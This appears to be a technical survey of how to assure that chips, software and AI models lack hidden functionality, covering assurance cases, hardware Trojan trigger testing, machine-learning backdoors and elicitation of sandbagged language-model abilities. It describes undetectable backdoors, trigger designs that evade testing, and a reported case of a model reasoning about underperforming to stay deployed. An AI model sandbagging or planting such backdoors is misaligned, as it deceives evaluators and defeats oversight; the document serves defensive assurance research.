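# Assurance that hidden functionality is absent from chips, software and AI models

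## What a claim of absence asserts, and how an assurance case supports it

A claim of absence is a statement that a chip, a program or an AI model does nothing beyond its known functions. Buyers need such claims when they install equipment from a supplier they cannot observe. Regulators may need them before they certify a product, and developers may need them about their own AI models. Ordinary testing can show that a product does what its maker promised, but it is harder to show that the product does nothing else. People who work on chips, aircraft software, cryptography and machine learning have each had to find ways to show this.

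*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier to decide loan applications. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount and returns a yes or a no. The bank does not trust the company, so it tests the classifier on applications it kept back, and the classifier does well. But the company may have built it so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval, and the company could then sell that trick to applicants. The applications the bank kept back would almost never contain the change, so the bank would see the same test result with or without the backdoor. It would need other evidence to justify saying that the classifier has no backdoor.

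### What is supposed to be absent

The broadest term for the bank's worry is *hidden functionality*, which means behaviour that a system can produce but that its documentation omits and ordinary use does not reveal. MITRE's *Hidden Functionality*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has nearly the same definition, and adds that the function cannot be reached through an obvious interface or command. GCVE's *Hidden Functionality*, a vulnerability database's fuller copy of the entry, lists malicious code, "Easter eggs" such as games that programmers hide in a product, and fixed accounts that developers leave in to make maintenance cheaper. An attacker can get in through a maintenance account even if the developers meant no harm by it.

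A *backdoor* is hidden functionality that someone planted on purpose and that activates on an input or condition known to its maker, called the *trigger*. The trigger may be a fixed pattern, which the bank might find by chance, or it may vary with the input. In the version that Goldwasser and colleagues study, the trainer uses a secret key to compute, for any application, a small change that flips the decision.

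A *hidden capability* is an ability that an AI model has but does not show in the usual tests. It may be unplanned, because training can leave a model able to do things that its developers neither aimed at nor looked for. Good training records might expose the tampering needed to plant a backdoor, but an ability that simply arose in training involves no tampering to find. Comparison with a clean model fails too. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoored classifier by contrast with the one that honest training would have produced, and that honest model can have the same unplanned ability. A proof that the company trained the classifier honestly could therefore settle the bank's worry about the company without showing that the classifier has no unplanned abilities.

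### The parts of an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries out the form on the claim that an advanced AI model cannot help with cyberattacks.

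*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Older engineering standards mostly list the evidence a maker must produce and leave the argument unstated. In an assurance case, the maker has to write out the argument as a tree of small steps, each supporting a local claim with evidence or with smaller claims below it. The argument is rarely a proof, because most steps are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

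Evidence about hidden functionality comes in three kinds. *Behavioural evidence* is what a system does when given inputs, such as the applications the bank kept back. *Structural evidence* is what an examiner finds in the system's design, code, circuitry or weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts). *Provenance evidence* consists of records or proofs of who built the system, how, and from what.

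A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim, or a step supporting it, might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, sort defeaters by what they attack. For example, the bank might argue that the classifier has no backdoor because it passed a test for suspicious changes of answer. If a former employee of the trainer reveals a working trigger, that is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim is false. If the bank's staff ran the test on last month's version of the file, that is an undermining defeater, because the evidence is bad. If the test altered one field at a time but a trigger could be spread across several, that is an undercutting defeater, because the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, even though the evidence is sound. In the last two cases, the classifier might still have no backdoor, but the bank's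 argument no longer gives it a reason to think so.

### Two ways to argue a negative

One way to argue that a system contains nothing extra is to account for everything it does contain. Civil aviation takes this approach. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, calls for verification that "provides confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". For the software's top-level requirements, Rushby splits this job into showing that they include everything the aircraft system needs from the software and showing that they include nothing it does not need. The second part is a claim of absence, and it can easily be left unsupported. Rushby's reconstruction based it on an objective whose title suggested tracing each software requirement back to a system requirement. The text under the title suggested tracing in the opposite direction, which would show that nothing is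 missing but reveal little about what is unnecessary.

Testers can write their tests from the requirements alone and then measure how much of the program those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, no tested requirement accounts for it, and someone has to explain why it is there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, mention that modified condition/decision coverage, a strict measure of this kind, could justify the claim that a program contains no unintended functions.

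A newer scheme, the Overarching Properties, is less demanding because it allows surplus parts if they are harmless. Daw and Holloway describe it in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. It grew out of a workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its "innocuity" property requires that any part of the product not needed for the intended behaviour have no unacceptable impact. One case study covers a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft power supply. Its assessors established innocuity, but they could not fully show that the network did its intended job, because of doubts about how representative the data were. This result is only partly encouraging, since a network that only reports on a battery probably has few ways to do damage, while the bank's classifier would do its damage through the output the bank paid for.

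The bank can't easily make the positive argument for a trained classifier, because nobody wrote the classifier's numbers to meet a requirement, so they can't be traced to one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that finding reasons after the fact may be infeasible for machine-learned systems, because these systems lack the structure and design that could supply them.

The remaining approach is *eliminative argumentation*, which has roots in Francis Bacon's philosophy of science. The bank starts from the opposite claim, "the classifier has a backdoor", lists every way that could be true, and refutes each one. If the list is complete, the original claim follows. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates why completeness matters with the example of an electrician who argues that a newly installed light works because the bulb, the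 switch and the wiring are all in order. The argument also needs a side claim that these are the only cases to consider. Someone then objects that all three could be fine today but the bulb could burn out soon. The conclusion is no longer supported, even though every item on the list is still true.

The bank's list might run as follows:

- the trainer slipped doctored examples into the training data;
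- it altered the weights afterwards;
- it rigged the random numbers that training starts from;
- the software that runs the classifier intercepts certain applications.

The bank may be able to refute all four, but running more tests against them doesn't support the separate claim that there is no fifth. Goodenough and colleagues concede that nobody will ever identify all potential defeaters, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that someone who reasons from a list of hazards is really saying that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

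Goodenough and colleagues score progress down the list as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. Their own example shows that this score depends on how the doubts are divided. A small program has four blocks of code and just two paths through it, and one successful test runs through three of the blocks. Counting a possible error in each block as a doubt gives a score of 3/4. Counting a possible error in each path instead gives 1/2, although the evidence is the same and one doubt remains in both cases. A supplier could therefore raise the score by splitting up the easy doubts.

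### Recording the doubt that remains

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method for building these cases, which Bloomfield, Rushby and their collaborators have developed along with supporting software. They want a case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that its makers are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Developers and reviewers may attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the argument. The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, as does every higher claim that depends on it. These claims stay unsupported until someone refutes the doubt, repairs the case or the system, or openly accepts the doubt as residual.

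Acceptance has rules. Bloomfield and Rushby grade a residual doubt by its risk, the likelihood of the trouble multiplied by its cost:

- A *significant* doubt is above the threshold of concern by itself, and nobody may leave it standing.
- A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many together could cross it. When an automatic checker cannot settle some question about the code and a fallible human waves it through, ten such cases might be acceptable and a hundred not.
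- *Negligible* doubts stay below the threshold even in bulk.

They also derive an upper bound on the chance that the top claim is false:

P(claim false) ≤ P(gaps in the reasoning) + P(faulty evidence) + P(steps that do not apply)

The bound depends on the assessors having identified the residual doubts correctly. Their list of doubts can also be incomplete, but the doubts they did identify are at least recorded and graded.

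### When the failure has an author

Grading by likelihood suits failures caused by wear, weather and honest mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example is a system that tolerates two faults, where experience suggests that no more than two will occur on one mission. That experience is useful because the number of accidental faults does not depend on how many the designers prepared for. But an attacker who knows that the system tolerates two faults will cause three, so experience with accidental faults does not show how many an attack will involve.

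The same goes for rare inputs. If an accidental flaw makes the classifier approve one bad application in a billion, the bank can ignore it. A backdoor may be just as rare among ordinary applications, but it works every time someone who has paid the attacker submits the trigger, so its frequency in normal use doesn't indicate how much harm it can do.

The adversary also makes a gap in the list more dangerous. In an ordinary hazard analysis, a forgotten item is an oversight that may well never matter. But a trainer who knows or can guess which possibilities the bank will rule out has every reason to choose one that it will not, so a backdoor is most likely to be among the possibilities the bank forgot. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that certain kinds of classifier can contain backdoors that no feasible examination will find, even if the bank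 has listed the possibility.

### Making the claim small enough to support

When a defeater cannot be eliminated, the only options, according to Goodenough and colleagues, are to fix the system or change the claim. If a device sometimes fails in the cold, its maker can claim that it works reliably as long as nobody uses it below freezing. The bank can also narrow its claim, and it has several things to specify.

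A claim of absence should specify which functions it covers. For a bank's model, these might include small changes to an application that turn a refusal into an approval, but not leaks of customers' data. The claim should also specify which insertion routes it covers: the training data, the weights, the starting randomness or the surrounding software. It should identify the adversary, such as the training company acting alone or with help inside the bank, and specify whether that adversary knew the tests in advance. It should also define the period covered. In practice, the claim applies to one identified file until the next update.

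A claim of absence should also say what access its examiners had. With *black-box access*, they can only query the system, for example by submitting an application and getting back a decision. With *white-box access*, they have its full description, including all of a model's weights. Much of the literature on backdoors uses these terms for the attacker's access, but Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the examiner's. Their usage is more useful here because a backdoor that is undetectable through queries may or may not be visible in the weights.

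If a claim excludes freezing temperatures, the user can keep the device out of the cold. But an attacker will target whatever a claim excludes, so each exclusion needs some other protection. If the claim does not cover the surrounding software, for example, the bank should write or inspect that software itself.

Claims of absence vary widely in how much they assert, but in conversation people tend to shorten them all to "it's clean". The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

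| Claim | What it needs | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method M found no backdoor of type T. | A reliable record that someone ran M properly on this file | A botched run, or the wrong file |
| The system contains no backdoor of type T. | Good reason to think M finds type T, even when the attacker knows M | A type-T backdoor that M misses |
| Adversary A planted no backdoor of any type through routes R. | Evidence that closes every listed route, or covers every type that could come through it | A type of backdoor, or a way of using a listed route, that nobody considered |
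| No hidden functionality exists. | An account of everything the system can do, planted or not | Any undocumented behaviour, including an ability that training produced unasked |

All of these claims except the weakest, "M found nothing", are about the system rather than the search. An auditor can often establish the weakest claim in full, but nobody should expect to establish the one at the bottom of the table for anything as large as an AI model.

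### What a passed check is worth

Moving from "M found nothing" to "nothing of that type is there" takes some arithmetic. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the system is bad. Let d be the *detection rate*, the share of bad systems that the check flags, and f the *false-alarm rate*, the share of clean systems that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which passed is bad all the same is

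p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and the check catches 60% of backdoored classifiers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 classifiers, 100 would have a backdoor, and 40 of those would pass. Of the 9,900 clean ones, 9,405 would pass. So 40 of the 9,445 that pass, or about 0.42%, would have a backdoor.

Most of that reassurance was there before anyone ran the check, which cut the risk by only a little more than half. A bank that initially put the risk at 30%, perhaps because it knew the trainer had a motive, would still put it at about 15% after the same pass. To separate what the check adds from prior confidence, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a measure from the statistician I. J. Good, which compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Good's measure is the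 logarithm of that ratio, though they also accept informal use. Here a clean classifier passes 95% of the time and a backdoored one 40%, so the ratio is about 2.4. Repeating the check would not necessarily improve on that, because a backdoor that escaped once may escape again for the same reason.

The detection rate, d, is the number to worry about. Testers have to measure it on backdoors planted for the purpose, but a real attacker may have designed theirs with this check in mind. Against such an attacker, d could be far below 60%. If it falls as low as f, the formula returns p, and the bank has learned nothing from the pass. Cryptographers call a backdoor *undetectable* when d is within a small stated margin of f for every permitted test.

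## What passing tests shows about a rarely triggered function

Suppose the bank draws 100,000 past applications at random, runs them through the classifier, checks every decision and finds nothing wrong. Let r be the failure rate, meaning the chance that an application drawn this way gets a wrong decision. If the draws are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − r)^n. The bank can ask how large r could be before a clean run became a real surprise, with a chance of only 5%:

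(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

So after 100,000 passes, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The rule assumes that the bank draws its tests from the same distribution as real inputs, and that someone recognises any failure that occurs.

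An attacker breaks the first assumption, because customers who have paid for the trigger will submit it on purpose. The bound is still correct for honest applicants, but the bank wasn't worried about them. Running another million honest applications would tighten the bound without making it any more relevant. (An AI model that recognises a test and holds back, which is known as sandbagging, breaks the same assumption in another way.)

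The second assumption can fail even when a test hits the trigger. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Chip testers have the same problem with a *hardware Trojan*, a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture, usually with a rare trigger. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, examines a sample Trojan that is supposed to leak an encryption chip's secret key through a covert channel. A tester who checks only that the encrypted text is correct could trigger such a Trojan and still record a pass.

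### The arithmetic of a 40-bit trigger

Instead of imitating real users, testers can also draw inputs at random from everything the system accepts, so that every trigger has some chance of turning up. Suppose one particular 40-bit value activates a hidden function in a chip. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of hitting the right one takes about 3 × 2^40, or 3.3 trillion, random tests. At 1,000 tests a second, that is roughly 104 years, and a year of testing would have less than a 3% chance of success. Trying every value once would guarantee a hit but could take almost 35 years.

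Faster equipment, running a billion tests a second, would finish the 3.3 trillion tests in under an hour. But each bit added to the trigger doubles the tester's work and takes the attacker very little extra effort. With a 64-bit trigger, the same equipment would need about 1,750 years.

A trigger can also be a sequence of inputs. If the chip misbehaves only when it receives two particular 40-bit values in a row, this is in effect an 80-bit trigger, and 1,000 random tests a second would take about 115 trillion years. If the chip instead stores the first value and misbehaves when the second arrives, however many other inputs come in between, random testing takes less than twice as long as it would for one value. The tester usually doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect. The sample Trojan in the encryption chip activates after four 128-bit values arrive in a set order, and random testing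 could not feasibly find even one 128-bit value.

### Choosing tests with the design in hand

Many hardware testers have an advantage over the bank. A company that designs a chip and sends it to an outside factory still has the clean design, so it can simulate the circuit and choose tests likely to expose anything the factory added.

A trigger inside a chip responds to the values of *nodes*, internal points that each carry a 0 or a 1. Ordinary tests would soon set off a trigger that used nodes whose values change often, so testers expect an attacker to pick nodes that rarely take one of their two values, and to require several rare values at once. Testers can't try every combination, since even a circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible four-node triggers.

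The standard method for comparison dates from 2009. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, first simulate 100,000 random inputs and list every node that takes one of its values at most 20% of the time. They then alter the random inputs one bit at a time, keeping a change if it brings more nodes to their rare values. The aim is to drive each listed node to its rare value N times, usually 1,000, in the hope that the nodes in the trigger will coincide at some point. If a trigger needs k independent nodes whose rare values have probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the expected number of times it goes off is roughly

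N × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₖ

With four nodes at 20% each and N = 1,000, this comes to eight. With four nodes at 1% each, it comes to 0.001, and the tests will almost certainly miss the function.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried MERO on eight small benchmark circuits. With about 14,500 tests on average, it set off 93.5% of randomly chosen four-node triggers, while 100,000 random tests set off 88.7%. Random tests could not have done so well if the triggers had been very rare. MERO's tests made only 82.8% of the Trojans produce a wrong output that a tester could see, so about one in nine went off unnoticed. The team also tried Trojans that count occurrences of a rare condition before acting. On one circuit, MERO set off 96% of Trojans with no counter, but only 80% of those with a 32-state counter.

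MERO works poorly on rarer triggers. Lyu and Mishra (2021) ran it in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* and found that the rarest nodes in most circuits almost never took their rare values. On one small circuit, every rare node took its rare value at least 1,000 times, but the tests still set off only 50.6% of the triggers.

Lyu and Mishra's replacement, TARMAC, relies less on luck. It finds which pairs of rare values can occur together and assembles large groups of compatible values. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then computes an input that produces a whole group at once. That input sets off every trigger made only from nodes in the group. In *DETERRENT*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) choose the groups with reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, so that fewer tests are enough. They planted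 100 Trojans with four-node triggers in a processor with 23,511 gates and compared several methods on it.

| Tests on the processor | Number of tests | Triggers set off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random inputs | 25,000 | 0% |
| A commercial test-generation tool | 796 | 0% |
| TARMAC | 25,000 | 100% |
| DETERRENT | 1,304 | 97% |

Gohil and colleagues calculate that a trigger of twelve nodes, each with a 10% chance of taking its rare value, goes off about once in a trillion random tests, which makes it about as rare as the 40-bit trigger. On a circuit of about 2,400 gates, DETERRENT's coverage held steady as they added nodes to the triggers. So a tester who has the design can reach some triggers that random testing would take a century to find, provided the attacker built them from the rare nodes the tester is looking at. Gohil and colleagues state this condition as an assumption, and according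 to *TroLL* (2023), many other detection methods rely on it too.

### Borrowing from software testing

A company that buys a ready-made design block may receive the Trojan in the source code. Some hardware languages resemble ordinary programming languages, so testers can use software-testing tools on code written in them. A *fuzzer* makes random changes to inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. It is fast, but it tends to get stuck where the code requires one exact number. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the code, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them. It can find the exact number, but the paths multiply until the computer runs out of time or memory.

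*FuCE* (Debnath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) alternates between fuzzing and symbolic execution. In the experiments, the fuzzer ran until it had made no progress for five seconds, then a symbolic engine continued from the fuzzer's best inputs for up to half an hour. On S3CBench, a public set of designs with planted Trojans, FuCE found all 14 Trojans it was tried on, using 3 to 67 test cases and 4 to 274 seconds for each. Within two hours, the fuzzer alone missed three and the symbolic engine alone missed five. FuCE took 49 seconds to find one that each had missed on its own, a Trojan in a signal filter that is triggered when an internal result equals a particular twelve-digit decimal.

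The source code contained the exact number, so a solver could work backwards from it to an input. Some conditions, such as those digital signatures depend on, are easy to check but infeasible to solve, and FuCE would not find an input that satisfied a trigger of that kind.

Branch coverage, the share of the code's yes-or-no decisions that the tests have taken each way, is a weak guide to whether a Trojan remains. FuCE had covered as little as 57.5% of the branches when it found some of the Trojans. Continuing for up to two hours brought coverage to between 88% and 100%, and Debnath and colleagues concluded that no input could reach the rest. Their warm-up example shows that tests can also be too short, since its Trojan waits for a counter to reach about a million. Any tester can run a chip for a million cycles, but the counter will never get that high if the tester restarts the chip after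 each short test.

FuCE also needs a correct reference model to compare outputs with, and buyers often have none. The buyer of a design block typically receives only a high-level specification from the supplier it distrusts (Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues, 2021, *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing*).

The buyer of a finished processor has even less information, because they can't see its design. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an open processor of a similar kind. It identifies events that rarely happen inside that processor, such as unusual combinations of memory faults, and uses a language model to write programs that cause them. On two other processors, those programs produced more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events. Both were open designs standing in for purchased ones, so the team could check inside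 them whether an event had occurred. A real buyer would have to notice an event's effects from outside the processor.

### What the benchmarks leave out

All of these percentages are for Trojans that researchers planted. According to Krieg, nobody had reported a real hardware Trojan attack as of 2023, so researchers had no real examples to measure. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of planted Trojans so that researchers can compare their methods on the same designs.

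Krieg examined 83 designs from TrustHUB, the most widely used collection, and checked whether each Trojan worked as described, did harm, stayed hidden and survived conversion into actual circuitry. Only three met all four criteria. After conversion, the trigger in the encryption chip switched on immediately, without waiting for its four values, so a method that detects it has not found a rarely triggered function. In other designs, Krieg used a solver to look for an input that would set off the trigger and almost never found one. If no such input exists, missing the Trojan doesn't show that the tester did poorly.

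Chakraborty et al. and Gohil et al. excluded impossible triggers by discarding any that a program could not show to be satisfiable. This is reasonable, because an attacker has no use for a Trojan that never works. But it also means that software had already confirmed that every trigger counted in the score could be set off. A real attacker has a looser requirement, because they only need to be able to set off the trigger themselves, whether or not software can confirm that it is possible.

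The planted triggers were also random choices from a list of rare nodes. MERO's 82.8% is a fair estimate of its detection rate against an attacker who picks nodes that way, but not against one who keeps revising the Trojan until it passes MERO's tests. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) describes a benchmark tool that imitates the second kind of attacker to a small extent, by rejecting candidate Trojans that change how a chip behaves in its test modes.

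### Tests of intended use

Most testing in industry checks whether a design performs its specified functions, not whether it contains Trojans. Engineers call this *functional verification*, and they write most of the tests around the design's intended uses. Hallman, Landoll and colleagues conclude in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* that this has "little chance of detecting Trojans", because an attacker will pick a trigger that intended use avoids. Several of them worked for OneSpin Solutions, which sells a competing kind of check, but their reasoning seems right. They acknowledge that a basic system test would probably expose a Trojan triggered by a common series of events.

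Better verification tools don't necessarily help find Trojans. *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026) reports that a language model improved bug-finding on three open processor designs, partly by using records of past bugs to decide where to test. Past bugs show where engineers made honest mistakes, but an attacker has no reason to plant a Trojan in the same places.

Testing every possible input can show that a small enough part has no hidden function. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a tester can check in 50 days at 1,000 a second. This works only if the circuit has no memory, since a hidden counter could activate the function after testing ends. The tester has to look at the design to confirm that the circuit has no memory.

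For anything larger, the strongest claim a supplier can make from testing alone has to specify the tests. If n independent random tests showed no deviation from a stated reference, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the system will deviate on less than about 3/n of inputs drawn the same way. If the supplier also used a method such as DETERRENT, it can report the share of a stated class of planted triggers that the method activated. Neither figure bounds how often the system will fail when an attacker chooses the input.

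## Testing language models for abilities they may withhold

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. It gives the model 1,000 questions on hazardous biology, each with four options, and the model gets about 250 right, which is what guessing would produce. The model may still know the subject, because the test shows only how it answered those questions as they were worded. It might have scored 600 if the regulator had put a few solved examples in the prompt or let it reason before answering. Researchers call such efforts to bring out a model's full ability *elicitation*, and a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability unless somebody has tried hard to elicit it.

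*Sandbagging*, or performing below one's ability on a test by choice or by training, makes this worse. A developer who fears restrictions could train a model to do it, and a model might also do it without anyone intending it. Asking more questions doesn't help in either case, because a model that withholds its knowledge on 1,000 test questions will probably withhold it on the next 1,000. The 3/n bound on failures in random tests therefore can't be used to predict what the model would tell a user outside the test.

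### Models with a known secret

To find out how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues supplied some in 2024 with *password-locked models*. They trained each model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, so the lock works like a backdoor whose trigger switches an ability on. Researchers who hold the password can measure the model's score with it and without it. They can then try to recover the ability without the password and calculate how far they got:

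share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Mahran (2026) reports in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that *fine-tuning*, or further training, on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability in the 2024 experiments. Fine-tuning has since been the standard against which other methods are compared, and later studies have tried it on models whose abilities were hidden in other ways.

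### Fine-tuning as an inference

Fine-tuning could also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards does not by itself prove that the model already had the ability. Suppose the regulator trains the model on 20 solved biology questions, and its score on fresh questions rises from 25% to 80%. Twenty answers contain far too little biology to explain the increase, but the regulator should also run the same training on a comparable model that probably lacks the knowledge, for instance because its developer kept the subject out of the training data. If that model needs 10,000 examples to reach 80%, the first model almost certainly had the knowledge already. If it also reaches 80% after 20 examples, the training may only have taught both models something easy, such as how to lay out an answer.

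When fine-tuning fails to expose an ability, the conclusion depends on the method's detection rate, as it did for the bank's check. Suppose the regulator initially put the chance of hidden knowledge at 30%, and the method never produces an ability that wasn't there. A failure lowers that chance to about 4% if the method has exposed nine in ten known cases, but only to about 26% if it has exposed two in ten. These estimates also require the known cases to resemble the unknown one, which is hard to establish because the regulator doesn't know how the model would be hiding anything.

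Someone also has to write correct demonstrations for each subject, which takes a lot of work, and few people could or should write them for the most dangerous subjects.

### What the methods have recovered

The main benchmark of elicitation methods is *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues. They used password-locked models and a tougher variety, *circuit-broken* models, which are further trained to scramble their internal representations when the password is missing. According to Mahran's summary, prompting alone recovered the ability of both kinds to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability to write code. Hofstätter and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), but it failed.

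A method that needs no demonstrations would be very useful to a regulator. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) describes one, which adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but in a sandbagging model it may break whatever causes the underperformance before it breaks the ability, which raises the score. Tice and colleagues tried about 100 strengths of noise, with five random draws each, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models, between about 1.2 and 10.3 for models told to answer wrongly, and 3.1 and 5.0 for two password-locked models. A simple classifier using the ratio told sandbagging models from honest ones 96% of the time, on models it had not been trained on.

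In the most interesting case, nobody had told or trained the model to underperform. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, had instructions to do its best on school mathematics, but it also read a developer's note saying it would not go into use if it did too well. It got two-thirds of 30 questions right, and in its written reasoning it discussed staying under the threshold. Two copies with noise added got all 30 right and did not mention the note. This is a single model on 30 questions, but it is closer to what a regulator would worry about than a password is.

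Noise has done badly in later tests. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, mostly testing them on grade-school science. Noise recovered at most 3% of the gap on any of them, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. (A figure above 100% means that the model did better than it had with the password.)

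Their own method, reference-grafting, revisits steering. They record the activations when the model answers honestly and when it sandbags, and take the average difference as a direction v. Then, at about five layers of the network, they replace the activations h with

h − (h·v)v + t·v

where t is the position along v that they measured in honest runs. So instead of nudging the model along the direction, they set its position to the honest value. The same setting applies to every question, so it cannot pass on any answers. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on all eleven models, and two pairs of recordings were nearly enough to find the direction.

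Le and colleagues also suggest why earlier attempts at steering failed. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about 30, then rose steeply, so steering that stopped short of that point would have seemed ineffective.

Grafting also recovered 99% and 94% on two of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third. The direction carried over between subjects but not between ways of hiding abilities. One found on grade-school science recovered knowledge of hazardous biology, but one taken from a model told to sandbag recovered about 0% when the sandbagging came from fine-tuning. This limits the method, because grafting requires someone to first get the model to behave honestly at least a few times. With a few recordings made using the password, Le and colleagues recovered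 about 90% of the gap in hazardous knowledge. Without using the password, which is closer to the regulator's position, they recovered about 28%.

Grafting worked poorly on circuit-broken models. On one that Le and colleagues built, grafting slightly lowered the score, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The ability was still there, since the password restored it almost in full. On Hofstätter and colleagues' released circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the team looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and real recovery was 35%.

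In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) study attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They record every head's output on 400 questions in an honest and a sandbagging condition, and link the heads whose outputs vary together most strongly. The heads form clusters, and in all four models studied, there were fewer links within clusters under sandbagging. They pick the heads that lost the most links, switch them off, and then train a small adjustment to those heads on a few correct answers. On a general-knowledge test, a Mistral model with 24 billion weights scored 24% when told to sandbag. Noise raised this to 33%, full fine-tuning to 68%, and the head adjustment to 71%. Results also varied less from run to run with the head adjustment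 than with fine-tuning.

The first column of figures in the table gives the share of the gap recovered on Le and colleagues' own models. The other two give the plain accuracy that Niyigaba and colleagues measured on pairs of smaller Mistral models from Hofstätter and colleagues.

| Method | Eleven password-locked models (share recovered) | Two password-locked Mistral models (accuracy) | Two circuit-broken Mistral models (accuracy) |
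| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight noise | 0–3% | 16%, 16% | 0%, 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 90–103% | 28%, 18% | 58%, 29% |
| Reference-grafting | 94–101% | – | – |
| Head adjustment | – | 52%, 52% | 57%, 39% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | – | 58%, 51% | 27%, 28% |

Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the locked ability in one set of password-locked models but little in another. This may be partly because Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from a general-knowledge test, while the released locks concerned hazardous knowledge. Five solved examples in the prompt did about as well as the head adjustment on the password-locked pair, which slightly weakens the case for the more elaborate methods. The same prompts did much worse on the circuit-broken pair.

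Each method's detection rate depends on the lock, so no method gives a regulator a single rate to use in the calculation above. If several different methods all find nothing, that is real evidence against the kinds of hiding they have uncovered before. It is weak evidence against circuit-breaking, and weaker still against any sandbagging that might arise in a model's main training, where Mistral Large is the only example in these experiments.

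### A floor but no ceiling

All the methods above except prompting alter the model. Mahran asks what a tester could ever establish just by giving it inputs and reading its replies.

Mahran's small example has a judge who looks at worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final digit, so it sorts the solutions into ten groups of two and cannot tell the members of a group apart. He calls this sorting the judge's *partition*. In the test, the judge shows a solution to an examinee and accepts any reply with the same final digit.

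Three examinees differ in what they read. The careful reader reads both the digit and the reasoning, the digit reader reads only the digit, and the misreader reads only the digit and mistakes every 8 for a 3. The misreader has to give the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, so it must fail one of them. The careful reader and the digit reader can both pass every time by replying with a valid solution that has the right digit. Their replies are then identical, so the judge cannot tell that the careful reader sees more.

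A pass therefore shows that an examinee draws at least the distinctions that the judge draws, but the examinee may draw any number of others. A judge who took failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the misreader and clear the careful reader, who is the only one of the three hiding anything.

Even with a second judge who reads the reasoning, the judges still can't tell an examinee that is hiding an ability from one that lacks it if the careful reader keeps replying with valid solutions. The careful reader now fails whenever the original was flawed, but the digit reader fails in exactly the same cases.

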